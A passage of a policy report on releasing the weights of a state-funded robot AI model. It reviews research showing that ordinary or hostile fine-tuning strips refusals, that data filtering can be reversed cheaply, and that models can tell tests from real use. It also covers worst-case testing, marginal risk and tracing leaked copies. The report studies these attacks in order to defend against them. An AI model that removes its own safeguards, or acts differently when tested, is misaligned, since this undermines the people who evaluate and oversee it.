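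The effect also occurs in models that take sound as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three of them. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers had specially selected those recordings, so this figure is close to an upper limit and is a poor guide to the effect of an average company dataset. It does show that a dataset with nothing objectionable in it can severely weaken a model's safeguards.

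A firm that fine-tunes a model may not notice that safeguards have been lost. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, found that image quality often held steady or improved after fine-tuning while harmful output returned, so the fine-tuning would look successful to the firm. A test of product knowledge like Mitsubishi Electric's cannot detect the problem either, because a model can get better at answering questions about equipment while getting worse at refusing dangerous requests.

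Compressing a model may further weaken its safeguards. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier experiments suggesting that models are more vulnerable when each weight is stored in 2 bits rather than 4 or 8. A manufacturer that compresses a model to fit on a robot's small computer could therefore weaken its safeguards without fine-tuning it.

How much this matters depends on where the firm uses the model. If engineers use an assistant to search manuals, weaker refusals may do no harm. They are more serious if they lead the assistant to tell a press operator who is behind on the day's quota how to disable the light curtain, the beam that stops the press when someone reaches in.

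The scores also overstate some of the danger. In one case the judging program counted a request for hate speech as fulfilled although the smaller model's response was essentially harmless. The larger model's responses did become more toxic after fine-tuning, some of them extremely. A more basic limitation is that these studies measured the text, speech and images that models produce, so they cannot show whether a fine-tuned robot model would still stop for a person in its path.

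### Deliberate removal

Refusals are also easy to remove on purpose, probably because refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over the model's existing abilities, and a little more training can bring back the hidden ones.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained the larger of the company's two downloadable models to comply with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, describes the safeguards of open models as "relatively easy to remove".

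Altering the largest models still takes skill and a lot of hardware, but only one team has to do it. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people with no technical training can then run. "Uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

In a domestic release, a stripped copy stays inside one company unless someone leaks it, so far fewer people can use it. Some recipients may have lawful reasons to make one. For example, a security firm that tests its customers' networks might find that the model refuses half of its requests. Removing the refusals would not in itself harm anyone, but the stripped copy would be more dangerous than the original if it leaked. NEDO could allow such copies and require stronger security for them.

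### Filtering the training text

A developer that filters the training text relies less on refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of filtering on language models. The goal was a model that didn't know facts related to biological weapons but was otherwise normal.

The filter worked in two stages. A simple program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. Over 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and went straight into the training set. A small AI model then read the remaining documents and removed those it classified as likely to contain the unwanted knowledge. This second stage keeps harmless documents that contain blocklisted terms, such as a news report that mentions pathogens. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

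The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total. These documents inevitably included harmless biology.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on the full set. They tested the models with fairly harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the models could not compare the possible answers side by side, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably worsen their performance on other subjects.

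The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The result for harmless fine-tuning is more useful for a programme aimed at industry. When the researchers trained the filtered models further on ordinary text, the models did not regain the missing knowledge. The same fine-tuning quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method applied after initial training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material. A manufacturer is therefore unlikely to undo filtering by accident, unless its own data covers the subject the developer removed.

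Filtering has several limits:

- It cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered the biology questions well when the relevant passage was in front of them. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences survived an attack that used both further training and supplied text.
- It does not reliably change a model's general tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people or to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because a model learns them from a small share of its training text, while tendencies can emerge from almost anything.
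- A determined attacker can teach the model what it missed.

That last attack costs less than one might expect from the number of steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that work with proteins instead of words, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, and left viral proteins out of the training data. The filtered models, especially the larger ones, did worse than unfiltered models on viral proteins and about as well on others. But fine-tuning on the missing material restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

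They also estimate that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* by spending less than $100 on computing. O'Brien and colleagues had accepted that the need for computing would not stop anyone for long, and expected the data to be the main obstacle. Their biology questions drew on a collection that was part of a larger set costing over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data would take rarer expertise to produce. The two studies are compatible, because filtering can delay an attacker who lacks the data but does little against one who has it.

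Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute took part in both studies. The institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". It also notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. On this evidence, filtering alone is too weak a justification.

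Partial filtering of training data may achieve almost nothing. When OpenAI trained its downloadable models, it filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several sets of biological data. Wallace and colleagues compared the larger model with o4-mini, a closed model that performed about equally well on general tests but had not had its biological data cut in this way, and found no clear difference in biology performance. A funder should therefore ask for evidence that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge, since a developer's statement that it filtered the data proves very little.

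Physical AI is a fairly good candidate for filtering. A model that controls a welding robot doesn't need virology, so Noetra could leave it out of the training data with little effect on users. Filtering would not remove the physical dangers, because a robot's useful abilities, such as lifting heavy parts, can also injure people. NEDO would have to ask for filtering before Noetra trains a model, because it is too late to filter the data at release.

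### Training a model to resist alteration

Some developers try to make safeguards harder to remove. A common method is to simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights so that the attack is less effective. Ideally, removing the safeguards would then cost nearly as much as training a new model.

No existing defence comes close to that. Casper and colleagues reviewed the research and found that inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last several hundred steps. The inventors may have tried too few attacks, because a defence that stops one attack can fail against a slightly different one.

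Hossain and colleagues designed their benchmark to settle such disputes by applying the same range of attacks to every model. They added seven defences to each of three models with about 8 billion weights, and none of the defences withstood the full range of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. On the two chat models, four defences barely changed the harm score after malicious fine-tuning. Two others cut the Llama models' scores on a general knowledge test from around 40% to below 10%, and the models still became harmful under attack. The seventh lowered one model's average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

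Larger models do not seem to be harder to alter. In a smaller trial, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter as those with 8 billion. A defence that Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, had helped to devise fared no better than most in the benchmark.

The results are a little more encouraging for accidental erosion. After harmless fine-tuning, a version of Llama 3 with one of the published defences had an average harm score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, though it did no better against malicious fine-tuning. Some defences also worked much better against a deliberately weakened attack. On one model, a carefully adjusted defence cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. A defence that cannot stop an attacker may therefore still be worth having if most recipients are honest manufacturers and it doesn't make the model worse at its job.

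The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open models as a key gap in the evidence. One reason is that robustness is hard to measure, because a defence that survives today's tests may fail against a new attack. A funder would be safer assuming that a capable recipient can remove any refusal, and judging the release on what the model could do afterwards.

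### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI holds that a proper assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify a model, and it took this approach before releasing its downloadable models in August 2025. Until then, most developers had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which gives little information about what an altered version can do.

Wallace and colleagues played the part of an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and more than $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own best training methods, they altered the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyberattacks. They then tested whether either version would reach the level that OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological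 threats.

The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused. On four in-house tests, it scored slightly higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one and lower on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level.

The cyber version hardly improved and did no better than o3 on any test. Neither model completed any exercise in a simulated network without hints. The cyber version failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches, which specialised training did not fix. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field, and this contributed to the decision to release.

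The team also compared the model with open models that were already public. On most biology tests, at least one of these scored about as well as the unaltered OpenAI model. The team had not altered the other models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

The study could also have underestimated what OpenAI's own model could do. The team used fairly small datasets and simple tools and did not try to put back the material OpenAI had filtered out, so an attacker with better data might get further. The finding also applies to a model from 2025, and a more capable model needs its own test, especially as Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

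Still, the study is a much better basis for a decision than refusal rates because it measured the ability that would remain after an attacker had removed the refusals.

### Testing altered copies before release

A funder could require the same kind of test before each release. Tse and colleagues consider tests under hostile fine-tuning necessary for open models, and want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal states. Outside testers should do at least some of the testing, because a developer that has promised one model a year has a strong interest in passing.

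Such tests would cost little for a programme of this size. If NEDO spent $5 million a year on them, that would be about 0.2% of the $2.4 billion Japan budgeted for fiscal 2026. For a robot model, the testers should try to produce dangerous movements as well as dangerous text, for example by training the model to ignore people nearby. They would have to guard the altered copies and delete them afterwards. OpenAI did not release its altered models and described its methods only in outline.

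A funder should also require tests on copies that honest firms have altered. Before the general release, Noetra could ask five or six manufacturers to fine-tune the model on their own data and repeat its safety tests. This would provide the missing evidence on factory data. If the results showed, for instance, that training on operators' chat logs weakens the safeguards much more than training on maintenance manuals, which might do little damage, Noetra could warn other recipients.

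If tests show that a hostile copy is too dangerous compared with what is already public, the funder should hold back the weights. If only the honest firms' copies show problems, the funder can usually release the weights and tell recipients which safeguards they will need to rebuild.

### A retest after each recipient's fine-tuning

Tests before release cannot cover every derivative, so recipients also need to test their own. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest a model after any material change to its training data, training method, architecture or tools. A release condition could require recipients to do the same before they use a derivative.

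The firm should run the same safety tests on the original model and the derivative, and add tests for the hazards of its own work. A press manufacturer, for example, would test whether the model still refuses to explain how to bypass a light curtain. The firm can run the tests on its own computers and report only the scores, which keeps its factory data private. Small manufacturers will rarely have anyone who can design such a test, so Noetra should supply a ready-made one with the weights.

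A single safety test of a fine-tuned model can mislead. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same model several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. In the most extreme case, one version fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests and another 82%, a difference of about 40 out of 440. Results also varied when they tested the same version repeatedly, because a model's answers are partly random. A firm should therefore repeat the test several times on the exact copy it plans to use, and test again if it retrains the model, even on identical data.

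Noetra could also help firms prevent the erosion of safeguards. Hossain and colleagues describe defences that work during fine-tuning, such as mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, and others that repair a model afterwards. They concentrated on defences built in before release because the developer of an open model cannot make people who download it use the other kinds. NEDO can require recipients to use them through the licence, and Noetra could supply the safe examples with the weights.

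A retest will not stop a recipient from removing the safeguards on purpose, because the recipient can skip the test or submit the original model's scores. An honest firm whose derivative model fails can fix it by adding a filter or repeating the fine-tuning with more safety examples.

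## The risk a subsidised release adds

Tests on altered copies show how a model could help someone who wants to cause harm. But releasing the model adds little risk if that person can already download something just as capable. The risk that a release adds, compared with what people could already do without it, is called marginal risk.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for assessing it, which they based on threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps. One of their own cases, sexual images of real people altered without their consent, shows how they work:

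1. **Threat.** Name the harm, who would cause it and how. Here, individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this happens without open models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced over 100,000 such images with older techniques.
3. **Existing defences.** Platforms can take images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across several of them.
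4. **Evidence of added risk.** Open image models made things worse, because people could fine-tune them to depict a specific person and non-experts could then use the result. There were already real victims.
5. **Ease of defence.** Consider how defences could adapt. Many of the models ran on a phone, so nobody could stop them spreading, but a crackdown on versions tailored for abuse was feasible.
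6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what could prove the analysis wrong. For instance, better safeguards in future models would not affect those already public.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They found little added risk in the automated search for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six studies could still be right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that openness had increased it.

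The method does not compare risks with benefits, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. A funder therefore cannot decide on a release using this method alone.

### How the debate has moved since 2024

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with open models, but that reassuring finding is now out of date. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model. The model took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Researchers ran the experiment, so it is evidence of ability and not of actual crime.

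Developers have also adopted the idea of marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues gave added harm more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company can do little after releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal if a model only offers what is already cheap and accessible, and want the strictest checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones. They warn that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm will follow, since later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes the comparison less reliable.

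The overall size of the risk is still disputed. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### What to compare a subsidised model with

The risk added by a release condition is best judged against what the developer would otherwise have done with the weights. The National Institute of Informatics publishes its weights anyway, so requiring it to do so would add no risk. If Noetra would otherwise have offered only hosted access, the condition adds the difference in risk between a hosted model and a copy outside the host's control. Kapoor and colleagues allow this kind of comparison but caution against assuming that a hosted model is safe, because its safeguards can fail too.

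The state also pays for the model to be built, so before committing the money, a funder should make a second comparison, with a world in which nobody built the model. A domestic release should usually add less misuse than an open one, because far fewer people hold the weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

For misuse, the most important baseline is the best model that anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in November.

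Other measurements give longer gaps. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months. That spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), used different tests and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Three to eight months is a reasonable range, though the gap for a particular ability can fall outside it.

South Korea's national models are well behind the open foreign ones. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that the best, from the start-up Motif, scored 47 on another general index in August, while the leading closed models scored 61 to 63. The project's goal of 95% of frontier performance would have required a score above 57. According to Mozilla, the best open model was only three points behind the closed leader on 1 September, which puts it at about 60.

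Motif then lost its place because experts and users rated its model poorly. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) reports that the three remaining teams scored 37.4, 35.0 and 31.0. Someone looking for the most capable model to misuse would have had little reason to choose any of their models.

Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the Korean government plans a separate programme for frontier models, starting in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (about $3 billion). If the programme succeeds, Korea will need a stricter release test for those models than for its current ones.

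European and Japanese models are harder to rank. Raschka ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models from any country, so Mistral's Large 4 is somewhere below it. Japan's LLM-jp-4.1 is at most about a thirtieth the size of Large 4. Size is an imperfect guide to ability, but a model that much smaller is unlikely to lead in general ability. If Noetra's first model only matches the open models that Japanese firms already use, as METI plans, releasing it should add very little to general misuse.

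A national model with a mediocre general score could still be the best available at something dangerous, especially if the state gave its developer data that nobody else has. A funder therefore has to assess each type of harm separately.

### Cyberattacks, biology and fraud

Free models can already help a lot with cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of today's leading open model, on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected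 company would be a harder target.

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models in cyber capability, which gives defenders with access to the closed models time to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A subsidised model would not shorten the lag if it trailed Kimi K3, but would end it if it matched the closed frontier in cyberattacks.

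People disagree about how well defenders would cope. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems built to stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used an open model to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both can be right, because Hugging Face has engineers that most hospitals lack. A funder should judge the added risk by the weaker defenders, since attackers can choose their targets.

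For biological misuse, the knowledge in a model matters more than whether it refuses to answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this freely available model answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. A national model's refusal does little to prevent misuse if a freely available model will provide the same information. The risk would rise if a state-funded developer trained its model on material that other developers lack, such as unpublished pathogen experiments from a national laboratory.

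Fraud depends less on having a frontier model. A convincing email does not require one, and Kapoor and colleagues note that spam filters can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. Evidence from Korea also suggests that national models do not add risk by writing better in the local language than foreign ones. 서 (2026), in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*, reports that when researchers at Seoul National University tested models on 9,396 questions in Korean, foreign models had the top score in all seven areas. Google's Gemma 4, which anyone can download, was the best at following instructions. The Korean models in the test were older than those in the national contest, so newer ones may do better. Voice cloning deserves a separate check, because Noetra's model is to handle sound and could become unusually good at imitating Japanese speakers.

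### Accidents with robots

Refusal training does little to prevent most robot accidents, because they do not begin with a harmful request. For example, an operator might ask a robot to move a pallet, and the model might fail to detect a colleague behind it or misjudge how far the load will swing. Stopping is not always safe, since an arm that lets go halfway through a lift can drop the part on someone.

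Refusals still matter when the robot takes spoken orders or when a recipient tries to turn the model into a weapon. For ordinary accidents, the important protections are physical ones that work even if the model is wrong: fences, limits on speed and force, and an emergency stop on a separate controller.

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the separate sensors that stop a robot when the model makes a mistake. Suppose 10,000 robots each run for 2,000 hours a year, and the model overlooks a person in the robot's path once every million hours. That makes 20 dangerous errors a year. If a separate sensor stops the robot in 99% of these cases, there is one collision every five years on average. If factories trust the model and install cheaper sensors that work 90% of the time, there are two collisions a year, ten times as many, even though the model is the same.

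A model that trails its competitors is also less reassuring when the risk is accidents than when it is misuse. An attacker will ignore a mediocre national model and download a better one, but a factory may choose it because it is Japanese, cheap and able to run offline. If it fails to detect people more often than the model or conventional machine it replaces, releasing it adds accidents. If it fails less often, releasing it could prevent some, unless the number of robots grows faster than the error rate falls.

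Existing benchmarks don't reveal much about the risk a release would add. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that scores on its furniture-assembly test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open models about seven months behind. The models reasoned about 60 photographs and did not have to move anything. Before a release, Noetra would need to count the model's dangerous errors on real machines and compare that number with the count for the systems factories use now.

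### When small increases add up

Judging each release against the last one lets the total risk climb, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a funder approves any model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. Ten such releases could raise the risk by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though each decision looked cautious. Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate safety before a release instead of relying on precedent, which would avoid this problem.

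A funder could instead measure every release against a fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2026, and allow a total increase of 20%. If each release raised the existing risk by 5%, the fourth would exceed the limit. But a fixed baseline may also block releases that add no risk. If foreign developers had already raised the risk by 63%, NEDO would have to withhold even a model that was worse than theirs in every respect. That would deprive Japanese manufacturers of the weights without stopping criminals from using the foreign models.

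A better rule for a single funder is to leave its own earlier releases out of the baseline but include everyone else's. Five yearly releases from Noetra that each added 5% would then count as a combined increase of 28%, while a model that only matched free foreign ones would still pass.

This does not help if ten governments each release one model that adds 5%. Each would see only its own small increase, and the total would again be 63%. To prevent that, governments would have to agree on a ceiling on ability above which none of them requires release, whatever is already public. The ceiling would sometimes block a harmless release. That is justified for biological weapons and the most serious cyberattacks, because a mistaken comparison could lead to many deaths and nobody could recall the weights. For fraud, the ceiling would probably do more harm than good.

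## Tracing an incident to a model and a responsible firm

Even if a release adds little risk, some robots will injure people and some users will misuse their copies. Someone then has to find out what happened, so that the victim gets compensation and other firms can repair the same fault. Attribution involves three questions:

- Which base model was involved?
- Which derivative of it was involved, and whose copy?
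- Which party is answerable?

Which model was involved, whose copy it was and who is to blame are separate questions. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) showed from the weights that miqu, the model that leaked from a Mistral customer in 2024, descended from Meta's Llama 2, but Meta had nothing to do with the leak. Identifying the copy doesn't settle blame, because a firm whose copy appears online may have published it or may have been hacked. And a factory that disconnected a safety sensor can be responsible for an accident even if nobody learns which model the robot was running.

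### Logs and file codes

The best evidence is usually a host's log, which links each request to an account, a time and a version of the model. This link holds however much anyone has fine-tuned, merged or compressed the model. Logs have no statistical error rate, but they can mislead if someone used a stolen account. After the weights are handed over, only the recipient can keep such logs, and a malicious recipient can delete them.

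A robot's log can also record a hash, a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. A hash can therefore show that a robot was running the exact file a firm had registered, but not that one file was made by modifying another.

### Comparing weights

Tests that compare two models' weights can show that one was derived from the other, but investigators need both models' files. The test by Zhu and colleagues relies on the order of a model's internal units, which has no effect on its answers. A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order, while separately trained models have unrelated orders. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether matched units are in the same positions more often than expected by chance.

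The researchers tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models. They found all 69 related pairs, even though one of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The probability of such a match arising by chance was less than 1 in 10^300. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by shuffling the units. A second version still works after shuffling, pruning (removing parts of a model to shrink it) and the retraining of individual layers, but its error rate is no longer exact. Neither version is meant to detect distillation, because a distilled model starts from its own random weights.

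Another method, *AttnDiff* (2026), compares models' attention patterns, meaning how each model weighs the parts of its input against each other. The paper reports similarity of at least 0.998 between original and merged models under eight ways of merging. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that extensive fine-tuning can weaken some older methods, clearly reducing similarity for two fingerprints based directly on the weights.

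A test of relatedness does not show which model came first. This matters in a recall because faults can pass only from parent to child. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tried to infer which model was the parent without access to the weights, using the probabilities that models give to chosen texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later descendants tend to keep some of that increase. A child should therefore clearly outperform its true parent only on the task it was last trained for.

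In family trees of seven or nine models, the researchers' main method chose the right parent 74% of the time if they had the actual training examples, and 56% if they had only similar ones. Guessing would have been right 13–17% of the time. Measuring the distance between models' weights found every link but didn't show which model was the parent. The main method assumes that investigators have every model in the tree and know which tasks the firms trained for, and it does not cover merged models, which have more than one parent.

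### Questioning a model from outside

If a suspected firm refuses to hand over its weights, investigators can still query its model. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests for inherited mistakes, using 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently and confidently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models rarely do. A suspect model that makes the same mistakes is probably related to the original.

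The researchers tested 770 pairs of models, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled ones. The method detected 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones. Four older methods detected 7% to 19% at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers did not test the method against a firm that deliberately changes its model's answers to the method's questions, and they warn against using a match as the sole basis for attribution.

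A 1% false alarm rate is too high for a wide search. Suppose investigators screen 500 models, five of which descend from Noetra's. They would expect to flag four or five of the descendants and about five unrelated models, so about half the flags would be wrong.

A developer can get much stronger evidence by recording the order in which it used its training data. A model retains recent examples better than earlier ones, and traces of the order survive in models derived from it. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested over 40 fine-tuned models for this pattern. For all but six, the probability of such a strong pattern arising by chance was at most on the order of 1 in 100 million. Noetra could use this test if it shuffled its data before training, as developers commonly do, and kept a record of the order.

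The same idea can work on text alone, which may be all the police have in a fraud case. A few hundred tokens can be enough if the developer repeats the last part of the model's training several times with the data in a different order. Without that extra training, the test needs several hundred thousand tokens.

These tests identify a family of models. If 200 recipients have identical weights, no test of the model's behaviour can tell their copies apart.

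### Watermarks in the output

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that a detector can recognise. A host can add it as the model produces text. A user who runs released weights could skip that step, so the developer has to build the pattern into the weights. A detector can then recognise it from the text alone.

Watermarks in weights are fragile. *OpenStamp* (2026) fine-tuned marked versions of a Llama 2 model on up to 60 million tokens of web text and measured how many outputs a detector still caught at a 1% false alarm rate. Detection got worse for every watermark, although the paper's own design held up best. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* that merging is an effective way to remove such marks. They simulated merging during training to produce the first watermark designed to survive it.

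Text watermarks would help little with Noetra's robots, whose most dangerous output is movement.

### A different mark for each recipient

To find out whose copy leaked, the developer has to make the copies different before handing them over. It can train each copy to give a different secret answer to certain odd questions. Anyone who can query the leaked model can then ask those questions to check whose copy it is.

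Such marks survive some changes to a model. *FPEdit* (2025) found its marks almost intact after quantisation, but merging with an unmarked model dilutes them. Most models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) kept their marks after fine-tuning on two other datasets.

Recipients can also work together to evade tracing. If two firms compare their copies, they can find and block questions that the copies answer differently. In *BlackCATT* (2026), which studied models that several parties train jointly, simple marks identified a lone leaker but failed when leakers colluded. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving each mark to a random subset of recipients, so that any group of colluders is likely to have some marks in common.

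For example, suppose Noetra makes 200 marks and gives each of 44 recipients a random half of them. If one firm leaks its copy, investigators find about 100 marks. The leaker was given all of them, while an innocent firm was given about 50 of them. If two firms collude and block every question on which their copies differ, about 50 marks remain. Both culprits were given all 50, while an innocent firm was given about 25 of them, which is still a clear difference. With five colluders, only about six marks would remain, so Noetra would need to start with many more.

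| Evidence | Access needed | Reported reliability | After fine-tuning, merging or compression | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's logs | The host's records | No statistical error; depends on complete records | Unaffected | Account, model version and time |
| Weight comparison (Zhu and colleagues) | Both sets of weights | All 69 related pairs found among 210 | Survives long fine-tuning and pruning; can find shared parts | Relatedness, without direction |
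| Inherited mistakes (Zhang and colleagues) | Questions to the suspect model | 87.8% detected at 1% false alarms | Tested on all three | Family of models |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The developer's training record, and the suspect model or its text | Very strong evidence in all but six of over 40 models | Survives most fine-tuning | Family of models |
| Output watermark | Text only | Varies by design; falls with further training | Fine-tuning weakens it; merging removes most designs | Family of models |
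| Marked copies | Questions to the leaked model | Good for a lone leaker; collusion needs a special design | Usually survives fine-tuning and quantisation; merging dilutes marks | Which recipient's copy |

Most of these results come from language models with up to 14 billion weights. Noetra would have to repeat the tests on a robot model before relying on the results.

### The Korean dispute of January 2026

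South Korea's contest for a national model tested such evidence in public. The state-backed teams were supposed to train their own models, but several were accused of using Chinese components.

On 1 January, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model. Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale signals between steps of the calculation. He found a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction.

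Upstage replied the next day with a public briefing, which it streamed online. According to Digital Today, the company showed its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). It said the disputed weights made up about 0.0004% of the model. It also compared the tokenizers and found that Solar shared only 41% of its vocabulary with the other model, while tokenizers of the same family generally share over 70%.

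Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before checking further, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. His company, Sionic AI, then published a corrected analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which explains that LayerNorm weights are nearly all positive and close together, so even unrelated models get a high cosine similarity. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before calculating the similarity gives the correlation, which is −1.

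Measured this way, Solar and GLM had a correlation of about 0.01. An unrelated Microsoft model scored 0.02 against each of them, while a model fine-tuned from GLM scored about 1.0. This is good evidence that Solar was not made by ordinary fine-tuning of GLM, but Sionic AI cautioned that LayerNorm weights alone cannot settle the question. Upstage's training records were stronger evidence in its defence.

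Ko also complained that Upstage had reused code without disclosing it at the start. SK Telecom faced a similar claim about code from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both companies answered that the code for running a model is separate from the model itself, and that the licences allowed them to use the code.

Naver Cloud's case did involve weights. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026) reports that the image-processing component of Naver's model was 99.5% similar to one from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver acknowledged using Qwen's component and said it had comparable technology of its own but chose Qwen's for compatibility.

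On 15 January the ministry ruled that Naver had failed the independence requirement. In Inven Global's transcript of the briefing, *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails to* (2026), officials said that using an outside component was common practice. They objected that Naver had kept the component's weights frozen, as its own technical report stated, instead of training them itself. They cleared Upstage and SK Telecom, treating how the two had credited their sources as an ethical shortcoming rather than a technical failure.

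The ministry's rules had been unclear because they required domestic design and training but did not expressly forbid outside components. The Asia Business Daily reported that, later that month, a senior official said open models were allowed, but new applicants had to prove they could train a model themselves, for instance with logs of how its errors fell during training. Technical tests can show where weights came from, but a funder has to decide beforehand which origins it will accept.

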